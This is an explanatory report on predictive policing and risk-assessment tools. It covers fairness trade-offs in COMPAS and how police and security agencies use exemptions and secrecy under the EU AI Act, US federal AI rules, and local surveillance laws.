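Here p is the group's reoffending rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of reoffenders who are flagged. Correctly flagged people make up p × TPR of the group. Multiplying that by (1−PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing the result by 1−p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

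In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. The tool works equally well on both, in that 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A (50% reoffend) | Group B (30% reoffend) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and are flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
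| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B, although the tool has no rule that treats them differently. The formula also accounts for the disparity in Broward County. There, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the tool flagged 72% of the Black reoffenders and 52% of the white reoffenders. With these rates, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

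A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but another measure would have to change. If group A's rate fell to 17% and 60% of flags still proved correct, the tool could flag only about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders. It would miss 74% of them, compared with 40% in group B. No adjustment can equalise the false positive rate, the share of flags that prove correct and the share of reoffenders missed unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the forecasts are perfect.

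Which measure should matter most depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they are kept in jail, the false positive rate matters because it measures the share of harmless people who may lose their freedom. If they get a place in a drug treatment programme, the bigger worry may be the people the tool misses.

The arithmetic treats arrest rates as reoffending rates. If police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the difference between 50% and 30% arises because reoffenders in group A are more likely to be caught. A score can then pass Northpointe's test and still reproduce the disparity in arrests. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe examined what judges would have decided without COMPAS, so their dispute doesn't show whether the tool made sentencing or bail more unequal.

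### Could a tool be fairer than the people it advises?

The strongest fairness argument for prediction is that human decisions may be worse. In the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce both missed hearings and racial disparities in detention. Those gains depended on judges following the algorithm, and real judges often did not follow the tools they were given. Dane County's risk score had no significant effect on racial fairness, and Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

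Place-based software also has an unrealised potential to reduce disparities. In a 2018 simulation for Indianapolis, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the standard algorithm would have given Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol as white residents, and Latino residents two to four times as much. The team found a way to reduce the imbalance that made the forecasts less accurate, but potentially still more accurate than those of human analysts.

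PredPol did not adopt the change. Its chief executive told The Markup that the alternative version would give less protection to the neighbourhoods where crime did the most harm. A city might reasonably reject the change for that reason. But the company also did not give the study to the police departments using its software because, he said, it was independent academic work. Those departments therefore did not hear from PredPol how large the imbalance was or that it could be reduced.

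## What exemptions do AI rules give police and security agencies?

The European Union's AI Act excludes national security and gives police lighter duties than other users of high-risk AI. US federal rules also exclude national security systems, and they let agencies waive the remaining safeguards for their own tools. Neither set of rules requires a city police force to test the maps it uses to predict where crime will happen, so those maps barely need an exemption.

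The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Companies that build high-risk systems must test and document them, and organisations that use them must keep logs and assign trained people to oversee them. Most other uses have few obligations. The Act contains all five types of exemption.

### National security is outside the AI Act

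Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the AI Act if they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The exemption applies whether the user is an intelligence agency or a private contractor, and the 2026 amendments did not change it.

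The exemption depends heavily on the word "exclusively". The Act doesn't cover software that an intelligence service buys to look for bomb plots in phone records, unless the supplier also markets it to detectives who investigate drug gangs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this rule on mixed purposes comes from a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act.

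The AI Act does not define national security. The EU's Court of Justice has defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, and gave terrorism as an example of a threat. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) shows that EU law defines public security, the concern of ordinary policing, in nearly the same words. The court distinguishes the two by seriousness and timing, treating a threat to national security as grave and either present or foreseeable, and crime and disorder as a general and permanent risk. A judge may be able to apply that test to a particular plot, but it is very hard for a company to apply it to software it hasn't yet sold.

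Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, also argues that the exclusion goes further than the court allows. In a 2020 ruling, *La Quadrature du Net*, the court held that a national security activity falls outside EU law only if the government carries it out alone. When a state obliges private companies to take part, EU law applies. Article 2(3), however, exempts companies too. If Vogiatzoglou is right, the court could narrow the exclusion, but only after someone brings a case.

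Other laws still apply where the AI Act does not. Vogiatzoglou reads EU data protection law as covering a security agency's system if the personal data in it first came from an internet provider or the police. Every EU country is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. Neither replaces the AI Act's duties, such as testing a system for accuracy before anyone uses it.

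### How the exclusion got in

EU governments had been trying to write such a clause since at least 2021. Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to a draft electronic privacy law, to which governments added an almost identical exclusion after losing the 2020 case.

France then pressed to exclude security and defence from the AI Act. Investigate Europe (2025), a team of investigative journalists, analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The minutes for 18 November 2022 record the French representative insisting that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". According to the journalists, the proposal under discussion gave special freedom only to the military, and France wanted to extend it to any authority acting for national security. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later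 meeting. Someone on the European Parliament's side called the issue one of the toughest battles of the negotiations, "and we lost it".

Police lobbied separately. *Automating Authority*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing, describes the European Clearing Board, an informal body set up by senior police officers. An internal document credits the board's lobbying with "important changes in the Council position", the position negotiated by governments. The changes it lists include exemptions from publishing which AI systems police use. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but the final Act contains such an exemption.

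The final round of talks began on 6 December 2023. An official who was there told Investigate Europe that the negotiators worked through the night and only reached the bans at six in the morning.

### The partial ban on predicting who will offend

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone.

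Fair Trials, which had campaigned for a full ban, says in *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems* that this is weaker than what the European Parliament voted for in June 2023. Several governments had resisted a full ban. Spain's ambassador described predictive policing as an important tool in October 2023, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland spoke against a complete ban a month later.

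"Solely" is the hardest word to apply. In Chicago and Pasco County, staff had some say over which names went on the list. In the EU, police could have argued that such a list did not rest solely on profiling. The European Commission's guidelines are meant to prevent this argument. They require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful, so a quick look down the list should not count. But the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the Commission published them two days after the ban took effect.

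The article also makes an exception that lets police use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity. The word "already" suggests that the facts must come first. For example, a detective with a fingerprint from a burglary could use software to help judge whether a suspect was involved. In Chicago, by contrast, the score gave officers their reason to visit.

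Neither the Act nor the guidelines define an "objective and verifiable fact". An arrest is verifiable, but it doesn't prove that the person committed a crime. Chicago's model counted arrests that had ended in acquittal. In one example that is fairly generous to police, the guidelines allow software to classify someone's behaviour in a crowd as a sign that they are preparing a crime, if the suspicion is reasonable and a person meaningfully assesses the result.

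Some tools are outside the ban altogether:

- Place-based prediction is not covered unless it profiles individuals.
- The ban does not cover administrative offences, which the guidelines consider less intrusive to prosecute.
- Nor does it cover forecasts of who will be a *victim* of crime, even though Chicago police used such a forecast to look for suspects.
- A fixed point total like the one in Los Angeles may not be an AI system at all. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and Los Angeles police had written the rules themselves.

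Tools that assess people but escape the ban are usually high-risk, so they still carry duties.

### Live face recognition

The most carefully written exemption covers "real-time" face recognition in public places. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using it unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. The third is looking for a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Investigate Europe counts 16 crimes on the list.

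This exception applies only in countries that pass a law allowing it. The police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. For each use, it needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, which must limit the time, the area and the people sought. In an emergency, officers can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.

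The police must also notify two regulators of every use, leaving out sensitive operational details. Each year, the regulators tell the Commission how many requests judges or authorities decided and with what result, and the Commission publishes combined figures. An outsider could therefore see whether judges ever refuse requests. But none of these rules apply if a government uses the same cameras exclusively for national security.

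Other bans restrict police less. The ban on AI that infers emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so police and border guards can use it. The ban on using biometric data, such as facial images, to sort people by race, religion or political opinion does not cover categorising such data in law enforcement. Neither provision requires a judge's approval or a yearly count.

### The register the public cannot read

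The Act requires most high-risk systems to appear in a public EU database. Article 49(4) exempts police, migration and border systems from this transparency requirement by placing them in a separate section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

Even the regulators get a shorter entry for these systems than for others, without the brief description of what data the system uses and how it works. Chicago published the inputs to one version of its score, but a European police force would not have to publish its system's inputs or even list them in the non-public section.

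Article 46 lets a national regulator temporarily allow the use of a high-risk system, for exceptional reasons such as public security, before checks that it meets the requirements are complete. In urgent cases, police may start using the system first and request permission during or after its use. The regulator's decision leaves a record, but the public may never see it.

### Later dates and the Digital Omnibus

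Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police, border and court systems, and for hiring and education tools. According to its preamble, the delay happened because technical standards and national regulators were not in place on time.

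Public authorities get much longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems they already use into line. The old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows that the Omnibus kept this deadline but applied it to more systems, by moving the cut-off for being in use from August 2026 to December 2027. A police force that started using a risk score in October 2026 would have had to comply immediately under the old rules, but now has nearly four more years.

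The extension also helps vendors. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a product before the cut-off, further copies of the same design get the same grace period. One early sale could therefore let a company keep selling an untested product to other police forces until 2030.

The EU's own large databases for policing and migration have until 31 December 2030 to bring AI components introduced before August 2027 into line with the AI Act. The Act's bans already apply to these databases, so Statewatch overstates slightly when it calls this a total exemption until 2030.

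The Omnibus made some smaller changes that affect police:

- Equality bodies and other rights watchdogs now request documents about an AI system through the national regulator. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask an agency directly.
- The Commission's AI Office gained more power over systems built on general-purpose models, but systems that police and border agencies provide themselves stay largely with national regulators.
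- A new ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026, leaves room for authorities to generate it lawfully when investigating crime.

### Three tools under the Act

A police force in an EU country might begin using three AI systems in early 2027. The first forecasts which streets will have burglaries. The second, trained on police records, scores people on their risk of committing violence. The third scores travellers using their booking data and past entries. Border officers read the reasons for each high score and decide whether to put the traveller on a watchlist.

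| Tool | Is it banned? | Is it high-risk? | Is it registered? | When must it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary map | No | No | No | No high-risk deadline |
| Person score | Yes, if based solely on profiling | Yes, if it escapes the ban | In the non-public section | Ban since February 2025; other duties by August 2030 |
| Border watchlist | No, if the officers' check is meaningful | Yes | In the non-public section | August 2030 |
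| The same watchlist, used exclusively for national security | No | No | No | Never |

The Act places few requirements on the burglary map because its list of high-risk police uses covers assessments of individuals and evidence, not forecasts about streets. The force could buy the software that failed in Plainfield, New Jersey, and the Act would not require anyone to test whether it worked. That would change if the map profiled individuals, for example by scoring known offenders and using their addresses.

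The same person-scoring software could be legal or illegal depending on how police use it. A force breaks the law if it sends officers to the door of everyone who scores above a threshold. It probably doesn't if detectives use the score to help assess people against whom they already have evidence.

If the government declares that the watchlist is for national security, the force no longer has to assess the list's effect on fundamental rights, keep logs, train the officers who oversee it or open its files to a regulator, even though the same software is scoring the same travellers. Without the declaration, the force would have had to meet these duties by August 2030, and a rights watchdog could have obtained documents through the regulator.

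The list may not qualify for the national security exclusion. If border police also use it to catch smugglers, its purpose is not exclusively national security and the Act applies. Data protection law probably applies too, since the booking data came from airlines. But the Act has no procedure for claiming the exclusion. No official has to sign anything or notify the regulator, so the regulator could easily never learn that the system exists.

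Vogiatzoglou doubts that agencies will use the exclusion much, because they often depend on commercial suppliers, who may not find it profitable to build a separate version only for national security. This argument is plausible for expensive products with many customers, but less reassuring for software that an agency can build or adapt itself.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international human rights law. This scope exclusion is optional, so a government may still apply the treaty to its security agencies. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

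The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A year after opening for signature, it did not have enough ratifications. Vogiatzoglou finds its national security clause especially hard to justify because the older European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council also oversees, has no such exclusion.

### Federal rules in the United States

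In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 Biden administration version, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

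An American agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office. In Europe, the regulator grants the comparable waiver.

The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these systems mainly by function, and more concretely than the EU does. They include systems used for intelligence, code-breaking related to national security, commanding military forces and operating weapons.

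President Biden issued a separate memorandum on security agencies' use of AI in October 2024. The framework that came with it banned some uses, required safeguards for others and allowed waivers. Officials had prepared the memorandum under his 2023 executive order on AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked that order and told officials to review everything done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. A new president could therefore withdraw the security agencies' rules without asking Congress.

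None of these rules binds local police, so they would not apply today to the forces that ran the Los Angeles, Chicago and Pasco County programmes.

### The United Kingdom and American cities

The UK has relied mainly on existing law, especially data protection law, to regulate AI. Organisations can claim an exemption from many data protection duties if national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence of the need, and people directly affected can appeal to a tribunal. The data protection regulator publishes a record of these certificates. The record is incomplete because agencies can claim the exemption without a certificate, but the EU's AI Act provides for no similar record. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for a similar exemption for police.

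Central government departments in the UK must also publish descriptions of algorithmic tools that affect the public, with exceptions for national security. Police forces may do so voluntarily.

Some American cities have gone further than either national government. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance barred city departments from using face recognition and required the city's elected board to approve policies for other surveillance technology. In emergencies involving imminent danger of death or serious injury, a department could use unapproved technology for up to seven days, and then had 60 days to report to the board. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the rules, letting police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

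## How have police and security agencies used secrecy and exemptions?

Police and security agencies have often avoided outside checks without claiming a formal exemption. US federal departments rarely used the waivers available to them in 2026. Instead, some reclassified a tool as lower-risk or moved it back to a "pilot". New York's police treated new devices as enhancements of old ones, and police in New Orleans received face recognition alerts from a private camera network. When agencies openly claimed an exemption, courts and regulators could examine the claim, and some agencies lost. These are only the cases that became public, so they can't show how common such conduct is.

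### What blocks an outsider

Much of the evidence on predictive policing became public in unusual ways. Inspectors general in Chicago and Los Angeles had legal access to police files, Pasco County residents sued, and PredPol left its forecasts on an unsecured server. People without this kind of access have to file records requests.

In June 2016 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the New York Police Department (NYPD) for its records on predictive policing. The state's Freedom of Information Law gives anyone access to government records, apart from listed exemptions. The police refused the whole request in 15 days, saying the records would reveal "non-routine techniques". When the Center appealed, the police also cited information security, trade secrets, internal opinions and confidential information.

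The institute sued that December. The police then handed over some heavily redacted emails and a set of privacy guidelines from 2009, six years older than the system. They also disclosed that they had tested three companies' software and then built their own.

The New York Supreme Court's decision in *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017) sets out the two main arguments in the remaining dispute. The official who built the system argued that anyone with programming skills who knew its weights could use public data to make the same predictions, which would endanger officers. The official who ran the vendor tests argued that the companies expected their results to stay secret, because small differences between products matter in a competitive market.

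The trade secret argument was weak because a product's score in a customer's test is not a formula, and other police chiefs would want to know the score before buying. Published research also lacks this kind of evidence, since nearly all the studies that test forecasts on past data report success.

The argument about evasion was stronger, at least for current forecasts. The Brennan Center withdrew its request for the code and asked for inputs and predictions from at least six months before the court's decision. Some delay does seem necessary, because most of the algorithm's boxes in the Los Angeles trial stayed in place for a month or more, so an earlier map would have revealed much of the current one. But officers in Shreveport said they already knew where the hot spots were, and local burglars probably did too.

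The judge, Barbara Jaffe, wrote that an agency must specifically justify withholding a record, and that blanket exemptions conflict with the law's purpose. In December 2017 she ordered the police to release most of the documents. After she denied their request to reconsider, they finished handing over about 2,600 pages in April 2019, almost three years after the documents were requested. The Intercept (2018) had already used some of the documents to report that PredPol and another company, KeyStat, had joined the trials. Before that report, the public had known only about Azavea, the maker of HunchLab.

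The police also told the court that a diligent search had found no audits of their predictive software, and a court cannot order the release of audits that were never done.

A company's ownership of a tool can also keep defendants from learning how it works. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge, who had a report from the COMPAS risk-assessment tool rating him high-risk, gave him six years in prison. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

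The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could see his scores and check the answers that went into them, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS and required each report to carry warnings, including one that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

A defendant who checked the answers behind a COMPAS score could catch a wrong date of birth but not a badly chosen weight, and a warning label gives the defendant nothing to test. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had trouble understanding how COMPAS worked. ProPublica could still test COMPAS without the formula because it obtained the scores under Florida's records law. For many purposes, access to the scores and outcomes matters more than access to the code.

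That access depends on someone keeping the files, and missing records can prevent scrutiny without anyone claiming an exemption. HunchLab could use household income, vacant housing and residents' age, among many other variables, and it built a different model for each type of crime. Because its logs were lost after Azavea sold it, Ratcliffe and colleagues could not determine how much measures of poverty had influenced the patrols in Philadelphia. The Los Angeles inspector general had the same difficulty with a database that recorded no dates.

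### The Border Patrol's "whisper stops"

American police need a legal reason to stop a car, and defendants can challenge how the case against them began. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also has its own policies. In 2017 it said the Border Patrol might hide licence-plate readers along a smuggling route during an investigation and would remove them afterwards.

The Border Patrol had no formal exemption from any of this. It relied on confidentiality clauses in state records laws, general appeals to national security, and traffic stops that hid the real reason for stopping the driver. The Associated Press report *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes the process. Cameras photograph plates, and software records each number with its location. An algorithm then flags vehicles whose movements look abnormal,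 such as a quick trip to the border region and back. An agent may pass the tip to local police, who look for a traffic offence and pull the driver over. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops.

Many of the hidden cameras became permanent. The reporters found some inside traffic barrels. One near Phoenix stood more than 120 miles from Mexico, although the agency usually works within 100 miles of a border. For a time, agents could also use at least 1,600 license plate readers in 22 states through one private company, Flock Safety.

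In 2022 sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and met a colleague. They held him for more than an hour and searched his car but found nothing. In 2025 a Texas officer stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone and arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer, a parcel company, said the money came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the company estimates it spent $20,000 on lawyers.

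Schott sued, and his lawyers recovered group-chat messages between deputies and federal agents that one deputy had deleted from his phone. The deputy testified that he usually described such tips in his reports as "prior knowledge". Former officials told the reporters that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where its license plate readers were. When the Associated Press asked for local records, lawyers and staff from the Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold them.

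Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the method works. One former agent claimed that 85% of stops found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. The deputy who stopped Schott found nothing and told him that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Neither man cited a count, and outsiders can't make one because a police report that hides the tip also hides that the stop should be counted.

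The programme continued after it was exposed. Flock paused its pilots with CBP, but CBP stood to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance systems. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (March 2026) reported that residents of Southern California were finding new readers that appeared to belong to the Border Patrol.

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed a second part of the operation, the Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which look through people's financial activity. One analyst told the Montana Highway Patrol that Kyle Olson's finances resembled those of drug traffickers. A sergeant then stopped Olson, giving an obstructed licence plate as the reason. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, police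 charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

Olson learned about the tip because prosecutors had to give him a DHS document. CBP confirmed that the teams exist but would not describe their data or say whether they get warrants. Reporters have found teams in two of its 20 sectors. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) describes the practice as bulk collection of bank records, but the DHS document only describes an analyst reviewing law enforcement databases, so bulk collection remains a guess. Unlike Schott, Olson was carrying drugs, according to police. That one find doesn't show how many people with similar finances police stopped for no reason.

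In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration was passing on tips from sources that included the National Security Agency, and that agents had to invent an ordinary explanation for how each case began. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, points out that the government had justified the underlying surveillance as purely for national security. A scope exclusion for national security depends on keeping such information out of ordinary policing, which didn't happen in this case.

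*CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's running record of the programme, listed no court ruling or policy change limiting it as of late October 2026.

### Federal agencies and the waivers they didn't need

Under the Biden administration's rules, US agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The rules allowed extensions of up to a year. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), an official summary, reports that agencies identified 227 such uses and that 206 of them (91%) received an extension. The most common reasons included unfinished independent evaluations and impact assessments.

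The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, accounted for 145 of the 227 uses, according to FedScoop (2024), a news site on government technology, so this does not mean that nine in ten police tools escaped the rules. The figure mostly shows that officials rarely refuse a delay when the alternative is switching off a system an agency already depends on.

The Trump administration set a new deadline of 3 April 2026 and kept most of the safeguards. This time agencies almost never asked for a waiver. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes one example, a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

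An agency has little need for a waiver if it can decide that the safeguards don't apply. The 2025 memorandum presumes that law enforcement uses are high-impact, but it lets officials determine that a particular tool doesn't meet the definition. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact "but determined not". Almost half of these 97 uses therefore fell outside the safeguards.

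Some of those decisions may be correct, but one looks hard to defend. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that carries out deportations, uses a Palantir tool called ELITE. DHS determined that ELITE was not high-impact because it only produces standardised address data. But *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites an Oregon court case in which an ICE officer testified that a raid was based on an "ELITE lead". The officer said the tool showed how many people were in an area and how likely they were to be there, but did not know what data the ratings were based on.

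This practice started before the current administration. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) found that DHS first classed 33% of its 2024 AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then cut the share to 20%. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* reports that DHS also holds that border surveillance towers don't affect rights because they only detect. Critics respond that the towers take high-resolution images that someone could analyse later.

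Even labeling a system "high-impact" did not guarantee safeguards. ICE began using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for agents in the field, in May 2025. By January 2026, ICE had not finished an impact assessment, a fail-safe or a way for people to appeal. The senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee said ICE officials had told his staff that officers could treat a match as definitive and ignore a birth certificate.

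DHS updated its AI inventory only in July, after missing the April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. ICE moved a licence-plate tool that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot" status and removed the information on its safeguards. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. CBP downgraded an identity-checking tool without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had published.

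All of this is known largely because agencies have to publish inventories, which let journalists compare January's list with July's even though the safeguards lagged. The inventories still have gaps. According to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), lawsuits over federal records revealed that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Mackler does not say how many of the missing tools DHS was entitled to leave out, and DHS decides that for itself. The corresponding gap at CBP has since nearly closed. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Defense Department does not have to file an inventory.

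In the same July update, ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants' risk of absconding since 2019. Mackler explains that one input was how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, so strict supervision raised the score, and a higher score could justify stricter supervision. DHS gave no public reason for retiring it, so it is unclear whether the safeguards led to the decision.

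### New York's disclosure law

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in June 2020, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. An inspector general must audit those policies every year. Police must publish a draft policy 90 days before they start using a new technology, but if they enhance one that already has a policy, they only have to add to that policy.

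The police often used that second route. In 2023 they introduced a robot dog, a security robot, a GPS tracker, a mobile fingerprint and face-matching app, and an augmented reality app. City & State (2024), a New York politics magazine, reports that the department defended its compliance by calling new tools "enhancements" of technologies with existing policies. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* reports that the inspector general's first audit, in 2022, found that the police had "largely complied" but warned that their approach could let them deploy new devices without telling the city government.

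New York is unusual because these facts came out through audits required by law rather than through a leak. In 2025 the commissioner responsible for the audits said that checking all of the department's surveillance technology every year was not feasible, so her office picks the technologies of greatest public concern (citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025)). In December 2024 it chose drones, and amNewYork reports that it found police using them without following their own supervision rules.

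The audits may have had some effect. When the mayor wanted to test gun scanners in the subway in 2024, the NYPD published a separate draft policy and took public comments for 45 days. The city amended the POST Act in 2025, and the NYPD revised its policies in February 2026 to comply. The department's *POST Act* page still describes the shorter process for enhancements.

### Face recognition in New Orleans and San Francisco

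New Orleans banned police from using face recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022. The new rules let officers use it to search for specific suspects in violent crimes and required the department to report its searches to the city council.

In 2023, Politico reviewed the first year of records under a conditional exception. Police made 19 requests, and 15 searches went ahead. Nine searches found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Anyone who read only these records would have concluded that police rarely used the technology and that its main problem was that it didn't help.

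In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that police had also been receiving alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 face recognition cameras. Since early 2023, its system had automatically alerted officers' phones when someone on its watchlist walked past a camera. The newspaper linked the system to at least 34 arrests, none of which the police had included in their mandatory reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts a month earlier to review whether they complied with the law. City leaders then considered a new ordinance that would permit live face recognition.

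In 2018, The Verge's *New Orleans ends its Palantir predictive policing program* reported that the city's police had used Palantir's software for six years to identify likely attackers and victims, and that even key council members had not known. Palantir worked for free, so the arrangement never went through public procurement.

San Francisco's police are under a stricter ban. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers there had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them, none of which found a match. The department acknowledged that the requests broke the city's ordinance. The breach was small, and the count came from the department's own report to the city's elected board.

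### Europol's data and the law that followed

Europol, the EU's police agency, could originally hold personal data only on certain groups of people, such as suspects, their contacts, witnesses and victims. Its regulation made no exception for large unsorted files. National police forces sent it such files anyway, including seized phone data, and Europol kept them without establishing whose data they contained.

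In 2019, Europol told the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU bodies, that it held data on people without an established link to crime. The regulator reprimanded Europol in 2020, and in January 2022 ordered it to delete such data, giving it a year to sort through what it already held. The Guardian put the data at about four petabytes, or four million gigabytes.

EU governments and the European Parliament changed the law before the year was up. Since June 2022, Europol has had 18 months to sort new files, extendable to three years, and it can keep unsorted data for longer to support a specific investigation. Transitional clauses let it apply this exception to files it already had. The regulator asked the EU's General Court to annul those clauses, but in 2023 the court ruled that the regulator had no standing to bring the case.

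The sequence of events matters to anyone designing an exemption. A regulator with full access found a breach and issued a binding order, but a retroactive exception then overrode it. The new rules can be defended on the merits, since a phone seized from a terrorist holds hundreds of innocent contacts and sorting them takes time. Europol also aims to train new AI tools on the data it holds, according to Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*.

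### Limits that held

Germany has the clearest example of a court imposing a limit. Under a state law, police in Hesse used a Palantir platform, hessenDATA, to search across separate police databases and find connections between people. Hamburg had passed a similar law but was not yet using it. Civil liberties campaigners and others complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in February 2023 that both laws were unconstitutional.

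The court objected that the laws let police use data analysis to prevent future crimes without requiring signs of a specific danger, and put hardly any limits on the data or methods. It did not object to data analysis itself. It held that police need stronger grounds beforehand for more intrusive analysis, but that lawmakers can accept weaker grounds if they restrict what the software may do.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court immediately voided Hamburg's provision on automated police data analysis. It let Hesse keep using its own under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023, and Hesse's parliament rewrote the law that summer. Hesse's police still have the analysis software. The ruling was possible partly because Hesse had written the power into a public statute that complainants could challenge. Drivers monitored by the US Border Patrol have had to wait for a traffic stop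 before they had anything to challenge.

American judges can also set limits case by case. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (October 2026) reported that a judge had thrown out evidence from a warrantless licence-plate reader search. The deputy had started following a rental car only because it had California plates. But a judge can suppress evidence only if police found some. Schott had nothing to suppress, so he had to bring his own lawsuit.

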